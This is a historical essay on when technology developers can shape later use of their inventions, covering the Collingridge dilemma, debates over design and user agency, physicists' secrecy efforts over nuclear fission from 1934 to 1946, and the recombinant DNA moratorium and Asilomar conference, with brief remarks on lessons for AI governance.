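# When a technology's developers can shape its later use, and when they cannot

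## What it means for developers to shape use

People who create a powerful technology often try to decide what others may do with it. Physicists, biologists, armed forces and software companies have all tried, with very uneven results. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA from different organisms, spliced together in a laboratory), and universities and companies complied. In 2015 biologists made a similar appeal about altering the DNA of human embryos in ways that later generations would inherit. Three years later, a scientist in China announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies (Vermeer, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, 2024).

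In both appeals, scientists addressed other scientists about genetics, yet only one appeal held. When can the developers of a technology shape its later use, by what means, against whom, and for how long? AI companies now face that question whenever they sell a general-purpose system with a list of forbidden uses. Earlier evidence comes from nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, cryptography, GPS and social media.

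### Developers, use conditions and levers

A developer is the person, laboratory, company or agency that creates a technology, as distinct from those who later use, sell or regulate it. A use condition is a limit that a developer tries to place on who may use the technology or for what. Developers have six main levers for making such a condition hold:

- Norms are shared rules of conduct in a profession. Colleagues enforce them through reputation and peer pressure, without help from the law, so a scientist who breaks one risks losing standing. A moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of work, usually rests on a norm.
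- Secrecy keeps the necessary knowledge away from people who might misuse it.
- Licensing gives permission on terms. The developer owns a patent or a copyright, or signs a contract, and can sue a user who breaks the terms or withdraw the permission. A field-of-use restriction is a licence term that permits some applications of an invention and forbids others.
- Design builds the limit into the product, so that the unwanted use becomes difficult or impossible whether or not the user agrees with the limit.
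- Control of supply means holding on to something the user keeps needing, such as a material, a part or a service, and refusing to provide it for the wrong purpose.
- Lobbying asks a government to turn the developer's condition into law, which leaves the enforcement to officials and courts.

Developers often use several of these levers at once. A substitute (another source of the same capability) can weaken more than one of them, because when one supplier turns a user away, the user goes to another.

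### The Collingridge dilemma

However developers try to shape a technology's use, they have to choose when to act, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that there is rarely a good time. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, its makers can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) reprints his best-known line on this: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the effects are clear, firms, workers and customers have adapted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

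Vermeer gives the example of the Domain Name System, the directory that turns the names of websites into numerical addresses. A different original design might have made censorship by authoritarian governments harder. But the risk was hard to see while the system was being designed, and by the time it became clear, a redesign would have been costly.

Most people who cite the dilemma stop there, which Genus and Stirling criticise in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Much of Collingridge's work concerned ways out. He wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose faults they could find quickly and fix cheaply, to keep several options open, and to favour many small installations over a few enormous ones, even at some loss of efficiency. His measure was "control cost", the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. He also named obstacles, including one that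 matters a good deal for developers: under competition, rival firms or states tend to put their effort into perfecting the same path and stop examining alternatives. A developer who wants to hold back therefore has to think about rivals as well as users.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with roughly forty years of environmental and safety regulation and rejects its strongest version, on which adequate control is never possible. Regulators often coped with new technologies because the harms were familiar, since a new industrial process may still emit a known pollutant. Risky research also proved easier to govern than products already on the market, because public funders can attach conditions to grants and the researchers mostly know one another. Regulators struggled more when scientists discovered a new way for something to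 do harm, or when the harm depended on how people chose to use a versatile product. They also struggled with loosely bounded fields whose parts share little beyond a name, and the article lists artificial intelligence among these.

Collingridge was thinking about society's control of technology, and a developer's position is a little different. Before release, the developer still controls the design and no customers depend on it, so changing it is about as easy as it will ever be. But the developer may know no more than anyone else about effects that appear only at scale, and may have a financial interest in releasing early.

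### Does design settle later use?

Scholars of technology have taken nearly opposite positions on whether a limit lasts when a developer builds it into the product early.

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that physical things can fix relations between people for generations. His famous example was Robert Moses, the official who built much of New York's road and park system between the 1920s and the 1970s. According to Winner, Moses had about two hundred overpasses on Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, which would make it hard for poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, to reach the public beaches. Winner also argued more broadly that certain technologies, including nuclear power, require particular social arrangements in any society that adopts them.

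The bridges have turned out to be weak evidence. In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) points out that American authorities barred buses and trucks from parkways, with apparently one exception in the whole country, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses however high the bridges were. Travellers could also reach the beaches by rail and by ordinary roads. The case for a discriminatory motive rests on two interviews by Moses's biographer, Robert Caro, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and the other with a planner who described, almost half a century later, measuring a bridge and finding it eleven feet high at the curb.

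Joerges's reply also has weaknesses, since parts of it rely on letters from engineers and other correspondents, and it doesn't refute some awkward facts. Moses did veto a railway branch line to Jones Beach, the best-known beach, and in 1951 he told the mayor that an 80-cent one-way fare was keeping low-income families away. If Moses kept people from the beach, a traffic rule, the veto and the fare probably had more effect than the bridges.

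The opposing view comes from a school that studies the "social construction" of technology. Klein and Kleinman explain in *The Social Construction of Technology* that this school starts from the premise that engineering never dictates a single design, so any design could have been different. Early work in the school looked mainly at how a design took shape, but Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, studied what happened after the sale, using the car on American farms as their case.

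Carmakers sold cars as transport, but farmers also used them as a source of power. In 1903 a Kansas farmer, George Schmidt, advised readers of a farm paper to block up the rear axle, run a belt around one wheel and use it to drive a corn sheller, a saw or a pump. Others ran washing machines from their cars, or hitched them to ploughs. When the same paper asked seven manufacturers about the practice in 1906, six flatly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the gearing that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds. Farmers carried on anyway. Kline and Pinch counted twenty-two companies that sold kits for turning a car into a tractor, most of which appeared around 1917.

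The Ford Motor Company at first enjoyed the publicity and printed stories of Model Ts doing farm chores. Its attitude changed as it moved into trucks and tractors. In 1916 it warned dealers that they would lose their dealerships if they converted Ford cars into trucks. In 1917, after launching its own truck, it told them not to sell truck kits. Kit sales still rose, and in 1918 Ford added that owners who made such alterations would void their warranties. The tractor makers' trade association asked the War Industries Board, which was rationing iron and steel, to ban the manufacture of tractor kits. It is unclear whether the board agreed. Kline and Pinch think better machines probably mattered most, as small, affordable tractors and purpose-built trucks gradually made the conversions pointless. Federal loans helped farmers buy these machines in the 1930s.

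The arrival of electricity in the countryside was a similar case to the car. Kline (2002), in *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity*, found that many farm families bought fewer appliances than the government's electrification agency wanted and used them in ways it had not prescribed.

Winner's view implies that developers have great influence early on. A limit in the design should last as long as the object does, bind people who never consented to it, and need no policing. Kline and Pinch's view implies that a limit should wear away wherever users have the skill, the tools and a reason to get round it. A maker then keeps influence mainly over people who still need something from it, as Ford's dealers did, and even they could switch to selling another make of car. The two positions are closer than they seem. Kline and Pinch grant that manufacturers had great influence over the form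 the car took, and Joerges grants that a wall stops most people, though he asks what happens when somebody arrives with a tank. The disagreement is about how many users can overcome a limit, which varies from one technology to another.

### How to judge a case

To judge whether a developer shaped the use of a technology, it helps to ask what condition the developer wanted, whether it held, for how long, and whether the developer's own act brought it about.

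The farm car shows why the answers can differ. The manufacturers said they wanted to protect engines and gears, but the timing of Ford's warnings suggests that it was also protecting a market. For decades, their condition did not stop farmers from using cars as farm machinery. Farmers were running belts off car wheels by 1903, and one firm was still advertising tractor kits in 1940. The practice eventually faded more because of cheap tractors and government credit than because of any warning. Anyone who looked only at the outcome would wrongly credit the carmakers' objections.

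How long compliance needs to last depends on what the developers want. Scientists who agree to a moratorium expect it to end, so a year or two of compliance may be all they wanted, but a developer who wants to rule out a use permanently needs compliance to last much longer. Whether people comply is also a separate question from whether the technology is safe. After the pause on recombinant DNA, research resumed under stricter laboratory rules and no catastrophe followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that we would expect the same outcome whether the experts had judged the danger well or everyone had been lucky.

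Cause is the hardest of the four to establish. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) mentions that the English left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because of a widespread but false belief that Parliament had outlawed them.

A condition may also hold because nobody had much to gain by breaking it. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, are a possible example. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, which would have been worth billions or trillions of dollars to the world. Yet the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. This may not show restraint, because Pfizer and Moderna might have received little of that value. AI Impacts could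 not say how much they would have received, and it calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt its own findings. A use condition is properly tested only when someone has both a motive to break it and the means to do so, including a substitute if the developer refuses.

### The trouble with famous cases

Restraint in developing technology has been more common than the best-known cases suggest. Maas argues that people remember new weapons and broken arms-control agreements but largely forget technologies that nobody built. Few people remember, for example, that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon, or that states abandoned most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. When people do hear of such a case, they tend to assume that the technology would never have worked.

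Famous cases can exaggerate developers' influence too. The biologists' pause of the 1970s became the standard story of scientists governing themselves, although Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* treats their self-policing as a small part of a much longer negotiation with people outside science. Retelling also changes the facts. Joerges traced the story of the low bridges from author to author and found that later versions made Moses an architect and the parkways the only roads to the beach, neither of which Winner had written.

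Earlier comparative studies dealt with this problem in different ways. Vermeer, writing for the American policy research organisation RAND, chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, chiefly because influential people were already citing them as models for governing AI. Vermeer states this criterion openly, and choosing well-known cases suits a study meant to check analogies already in use. The definition of governance failure is weaker, because it covers only bad outcomes that result from a breach of existing controls. It leaves out damage done by rules that people obeyed, which Vermeer's own account of the American restrictions on encryption includes.

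AI Impacts looked for technologies that promised large gains but that people pursued slowly or not at all. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied challenge trials, nuclear power and geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate. The group thinks geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Such cases can show that restraint is possible even when a great deal is at stake, but not how often it works, because the group deliberately chose cases where people had shown restraint.

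Neither study focuses on developers. Vermeer writes mostly about governments, standards bodies and the scientific community as a whole, and the people who held technologies back in the AI Impacts cases were largely regulators, activists and scientists at large. The cases of fission, recombinant DNA, CRISPR, cryptography, GPS, social media and AI models show more of what developers themselves did. Because all seven are famous and all were built, counting the successes and failures among them would be a poor way to estimate how often developers succeed. They are useful because the records show in detail who wanted what, how they tried to get it, and what users did next.

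## Nuclear fission: secrecy and advice from the scientists, 1934 to 1946

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution for England, tried to control nuclear energy before anyone knew how to release it. From 1933 he thought about chain reactions. If one neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) could make some element give off two, each reaction might set off two more, and the energy would multiply quickly. He did not know which element would do this, but he applied for a British patent in 1934. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart calls patenting the only way a scientist then had to restrict the use of his work.

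An ordinary patent is public, so Szilard also needed a government to keep this one secret, and he offered it to Britain for free. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of the bomb, the War Office refused it in October 1935 and the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936. The patent stayed secret, but this hardly tested whether secrecy could work, because the reactions Szilard then had in mind would not have worked. By December 1938 he had lost faith in them. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, then had to telegraph a few weeks later to reinstate it after hearing about fission. Chemists in Berlin had found that a uranium nucleus splits in two when it absorbs a neutron.

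In 1935 Szilard had also suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought his chain reaction was unworkable, suspected him of wanting money from his patents, and considered secrecy foreign to science.

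### The failed pact of 1939

Szilard was in New York when the news of fission arrived, and he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if they might die of it. In Szilard's telling, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but they disagreed about whether that meant playing down an unlikely danger, as Fermi thought, or preparing for it.

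On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few able to check whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard raised the possibility of withholding results and promised to send a cable if anyone agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and described his own work on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

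The Columbia physicists had made the same discovery that month and had asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold their papers. Fermi disliked the delay but went along with the majority. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction depended on that number.

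At the end of March, Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a better scheme. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along despite his doubts, so the main group still to agree was the French.

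Joliot's group cabled back that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Weart reconstructs several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in open science, and publishing might help the group raise money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. The French also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics department. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. Even if everyone kept the pact, manuscripts passing between four countries would probably reach Germany. Finally, a mistaken American press release gave the impression that a group in Washington had already published the French result.

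Columbia then published too. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Most of the relevant laboratories had accepted secrecy, but it collapsed when one capable group declined, and that group's paper prompted the kind of state research Szilard had hoped to prevent.

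### Censorship through the journals

The war stopped much of the publication on fission that persuasion had failed to stop. After September 1939 scientists in Britain, France and Germany no longer published on the subject, although American journals continued to do so. Szilard asked the American government's new uranium committee to act. At one of its meetings in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

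Szilard had already held back a paper of his own, completed that February, which concluded that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work. In return for withholding it, he wanted the government to take the research seriously. Albert Einstein warned in a letter, which an intermediary forwarded to President Roosevelt, that the paper would be published unless somebody stopped it.

Two more papers that spring showed how much secrecy depended on individual authors. Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard an article predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. That element, later named plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb, and Turner agreed to delay publication. But in June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published the first step of the same process, and scientists as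 far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these private requests into a system. As a member of a National Research Council committee, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee passed the harmless ones and held the rest, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled American publication on fission, with no government participation.

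Breit's offer to authors was close to the one Szilard had made in 1939. Working through editors helped because nearly all important American physics passed through one journal, and it also helped that Breit wrote from an official scientific body. But the war probably mattered more. The French had stopped publishing by then, and German troops were overrunning their country. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

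By the time Breit's system was running, published work had already revealed that uranium fission released two or three neutrons and that the rare isotope uranium-235 was the part that split most usefully. Censorship also could not prevent independent discovery. In July 1940, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a route close to Turner's to the German army. Similarly, after British government cryptographers secretly invented public-key cryptography, others discovered it independently. The drop in publications also gave information away. *Issues in Science and Technology* recounts that Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed that the *Physical Review* was carrying fewer papers on fission, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder.

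### Did the missing graphite figure mislead Germany?

The largest claim about what the physicists' censorship achieved concerns a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The practical candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the head of the physics department, also asked him to.

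German scientists later measured a much higher absorption, gave up on graphite and spent the war short of heavy water. In 1976, Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and recalculated the results. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, had measured how far neutrons travelled through a sphere of graphite from the firm Siemens. They derived the absorption from the formula

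σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here L is the distance over which the neutrons spread, N is the number of carbon atoms per unit volume, and σₐ and σₛ express how readily an atom absorbs or scatters a neutron, in units of area called barns. Bothe found an L of about 36 centimetres and assumed a σₛ of 4 barns, which gave a σₐ of 9.2 millibarns (thousandths of a barn). Using the modern σₛ of 4.93 barns lowers the result to 7.7 millibarns. Fermi made almost the same mistake, because both men relied on a faulty pre-war measurement.

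Even the corrected figure for the Siemens graphite is more than twice the value for pure carbon, which is about 3.15 millibarns. The main cause of the difference was boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons more than 200,000 times as strongly as carbon does. Bothe had tried to allow for impurities by burning the graphite and testing the ash, but much of the boron escaped during the burning. Fermi had encountered the same puzzle two weeks earlier.

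This makes it hard to sustain the old story that the Germans rejected graphite because Fermi's measurement was kept secret. His figure was 3.0 millibarns, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German programme, had already predicted the same value. Publication would have given the Germans experimental support for a number they already had. Park and colleagues think Fermi got so close to the right value only because of errors in his experiment. The Germans also worked out the impurity problem without him. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, found boron in the Siemens graphite within months of Bothe's experiment. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but rejected graphite because making purer carbon was "practically impossible".

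For Germany, that was nearly true. The purest graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and American supplies to Siemens had stopped in January 1940. Coke of any kind was scarce because steelmakers needed it. The Americans had doubts about graphite too, until they found an unusually clean coke from a Pennsylvania refinery in the winter of 1941–42. They then gave the project's graphite the highest priority in war production and set out to obtain 250 tons.

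Fermi's figure might still have led Bothe to suspect his sample earlier. After the war a Siemens manager claimed that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, but that would not have been enough to build a reactor. The evidence that censorship misled the German programme is weak, much weaker than the evidence that Germany lacked the material. The secrecy may also have misled British researchers, who, Weart notes, regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

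### Advice without control

In June 1942 the scattered American research groups came under the Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build the bomb. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, limited what each scientist could know, and the project made its nuclear materials at remote government sites. Physicists had earlier decided among themselves what to publish, but now they had to follow rules set by others. In 1945, when the bomb was nearly ready, they could only give advice.

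On 11 June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and their chairman, James Franck, submitted *The Franck Report* (1945). They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly, because physicists in other countries knew the basic science and the Soviet Union was too large to lack uranium. They thought rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb four years later, in 1949.

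A surprise attack on Japan would therefore bring on an arms race and destroy the trust that international control required. The group proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, the group thought the United States might still drop the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. But if international control looked hopeless, the group thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race sooner.

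Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, gave the opposite advice five days later. With Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, they made up the Scientific Panel that advised the Interim Committee, the government's group on atomic policy. The panel wanted Washington to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. But its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Szilard had taken out a patent in 1934 to gain proprietary rights in atomic energy, but the panel wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in it and no special competence in the political questions it raised.

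Neither paper probably changed anything. The Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American museum of atomic history. When Franck tried to deliver his group's report to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. Arthur Compton, a member of the Scientific Panel, attached a critical note, and Stimson may never have read the report.

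Szilard tried once more on 17 July with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which 69 others in Chicago also signed. The petition accepted that the country might be forced to use the bomb if Japan still refused to surrender, but asked the President to weigh the moral responsibilities first. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, writes that more than 150 people eventually signed and that Groves delayed the petition until the bombs were ready. According to the museum's note to the *Szilard Petition*, neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw it before Hiroshima.

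The scientists were divided over military use. The most senior of them favoured it, and the dissenters could not appeal to the public without breaking secrecy laws. The government controlled the bombs, the factories and the aircraft, so it did not need the scientists' agreement.

### Lobbying for civilian and international control

After the war the scientists were famous and could speak in public. In October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the army had helped to draft and which would give a new atomic commission sweeping powers. The scientists split again over the bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Lawrence, Fermi and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer found it acceptable, while many at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, objected. They feared military control of research and wanted to exchange information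 freely again. In November they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists to press their case.

Some legislators joined the opposition, Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, describes the first version of McMahon's bill as representing the project scientists' views. Groves complained that the bill's security provisions were weak and that it put atomic weapons in civilian custody. Congress nevertheless passed a revised version, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

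The federation, now called FAS, says in *Our History* that it was instrumental in this. That seems fair, though it did not win alone, and its slogan of civilian control made the choice sound starker than it was. The May-Johnson bill had also provided for civilian control, as the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out. An amendment to McMahon's bill also gave the armed forces a liaison committee to advise the new commission on defence. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian control, told The Harvard Crimson, in *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, that the final version was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

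The scientists lost the argument over openness. The act made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced them, and it gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material. The FBI and a congressional committee later pursued members of the federation with leaks and accusations of communist sympathies. The scientists had brought the atomic programme under civilian control but had not limited its military use, and it continued to make bombs.

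Only an international agreement could have set such a limit. In March 1946, Oppenheimer and other government advisers proposed international control in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They faced the problem that control required sharing knowledge, which could help a rival build a bomb sooner. Their proposals led to the Baruch Plan, which the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations that June. Under the plan, nations would hand over all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, which would also control the raw materials.

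The plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects historians' and policy researchers' explanations, including the growing hostility of the Cold War, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, an understandable suspicion since the United States already had the bomb and knew how to build more. The scientists had helped bring a radical idea to governments, but they could not make those governments trust each other enough to adopt it.

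### The dispute over the AI analogy

Hatz examined 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. They also point out that software is harder to detect than a nuclear plant, that private companies do much of the AI development, and that experts disagree about the danger.

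Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful. It can supply concepts, warn against methods that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a reasonable defence of studying the history, but it gives little support for copying a nuclear institution directly.

The writers Hatz reviews don't agree about secrecy either. Grace judges Szilard's success limited or ambiguous, but thinks his efforts probably helped bring about the later censorship. Ord points to the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project and concludes that an AI developer with equally tight security should still expect its main ideas to leak, leaving rivals close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe worry more about the harm secrecy does to an organisation's own deliberations and to trust between countries.

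Controlling supply has seemed more promising. Several proposals treat advanced computer chips like uranium, as a scarce input that a few countries could deny to others. Franck's group had considered a monopoly on uranium and expected it to fail, because a large rival would find its own. Whether chips are different depends on how quickly other countries can learn to make them.

Ownership is the difference that matters most for developers. The physicists of 1945 were working on a weapon that the government had paid for and owned. An AI company usually owns its model when a military customer arrives, so it can at least set contract terms or decline to sell.

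## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium, funding rules and a patent licence

In 1974 molecular biologists achieved a voluntary halt in several countries at once, which Szilard had failed to do among physicists in 1939. They asked for less than he had. Their colleagues only had to postpone a few kinds of experiment for some months, and everyone could go on publishing. They also worked in peacetime, and most of the Americans among them depended on grants from the same government agencies.

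The gene splicing that worried scientists relies on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one called EcoRI, which leaves short "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces of DNA it has cut will fit together. A researcher could use it to open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy), insert a foreign gene and put the ring into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplied, it copied the foreign gene and might also make the protein the gene encodes. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

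### The experiment Berg postponed

Alarm about recombinant DNA began before anyone had the enzyme EcoRI. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz also wanted to see whether the virus's DNA would reproduce inside *E. coli*. But SV40 caused tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that he would be putting the genes of a tumour virus into a microbe that lives in people's intestines (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted colleagues, found that some were also uneasy, and postponed the *E. coli* part of the work that autumn.

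There was little evidence of danger. Manufacturers had unknowingly given SV40 to several million people in contaminated polio vaccine, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates. About a hundred scientists reviewed the known tumour viruses at a conference in January 1973 and found no proof that any of them caused cancer in humans, though no one had yet properly studied the vaccine's recipients.

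Meanwhile Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, had hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus that could grow independently. He was reluctant to share them unless recipients acknowledged the hazard and agreed to take precautions. In August 1971 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis that he had several ways to force him to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the next month. NIH later asked outside scientists to sign a memorandum before they received such viruses, but some did not keep to it. Controlling supply gives a developer little influence over the use of material that reproduces itself, because a recipient needs the supplier only once.

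### From a letter to a moratorium

In June 1973 Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used EcoRI to join two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, those still present voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to set up a committee. They also voted to publish the letter, which warned that scientists might soon create hybrid plasmids or viruses whose biological activity nobody could predict.

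At Singer's suggestion, the Academy put Berg in charge. He met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a day in April 1974, and in their report that July they asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One was making new plasmids that could give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to produce toxins, to bacteria that lacked it. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. They also asked NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

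Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference* that Berg's group kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. The planned meeting also gave people reason to believe the halt would end. Some scientists still disliked it. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained that the statement was pompous, partly because *Nature* had dropped a word, which made the statement appear to ban research he had been doing for years. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, by contrast, stopped his own experiments of the first kind, pledged not to begin any of the second, and sent hundreds of colleagues a sixteen-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

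Grace finds that everyone observed the moratorium, even those who disagreed with it. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so strictly this means only that no breach is known. But the field was small, its members constantly met and exchanged materials, and a scientist who published a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. Waiting about seven months was a small burden compared with being exposed.

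### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had made the final choice of whom to invite. Sixteen journalists also attended, after promising to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the audience that if they could not reach a consensus there was no one else to turn to.

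The participants had great trouble agreeing. A working group on plasmids had written a long and cautious classification of experiments. The group on animal viruses wrote two pages recommending that most experiments follow existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. Only Lewis dissented, because he wanted work with animal viruses to wait for carriers that could not survive outside the laboratory. Watson had signed the call for a moratorium but now wanted it lifted without the plasmid group's restrictions. Singer demanded to know what had changed in six months.

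Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, helped resolve the impasse by championing "biological containment", the use of carriers and hosts too weak to survive outside the laboratory. If the organism was safer, scientists could do more experiments without expensive new buildings. A group of virus specialists worked late that night and had drafted a design for a safer carrier by morning. The virus panel then amended its report to recommend biological as well as physical containment, and all eight members signed it.

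On the third evening, lawyers told the meeting that the public would insist on a say. One of them, Roger Dworkin, explained how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident and suggested that even the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over their work. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner forced one on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over". It passed overwhelmingly. When Berg put the whole statement to the meeting just before lunch, only four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

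Grace reports that the organisers edited the text again after the vote, which annoyed some participants, and that Cohen and Boyer later said people had been afraid to say what they thought. Cohen's loud objection suggests that fear did not silence everyone. But a small committee controlled the text, and it had told the participants from the start that it would report to the Academy whatever they decided.

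The next day the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, making a norm among scientists a condition of their funding.

### The NIH Guidelines

NIH released the full Guidelines in June 1976, after a public hearing. The risks were still hypothetical, as Talbot notes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, so the committee had to grade experiments by informed guesswork. It assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical and a level of biological containment.

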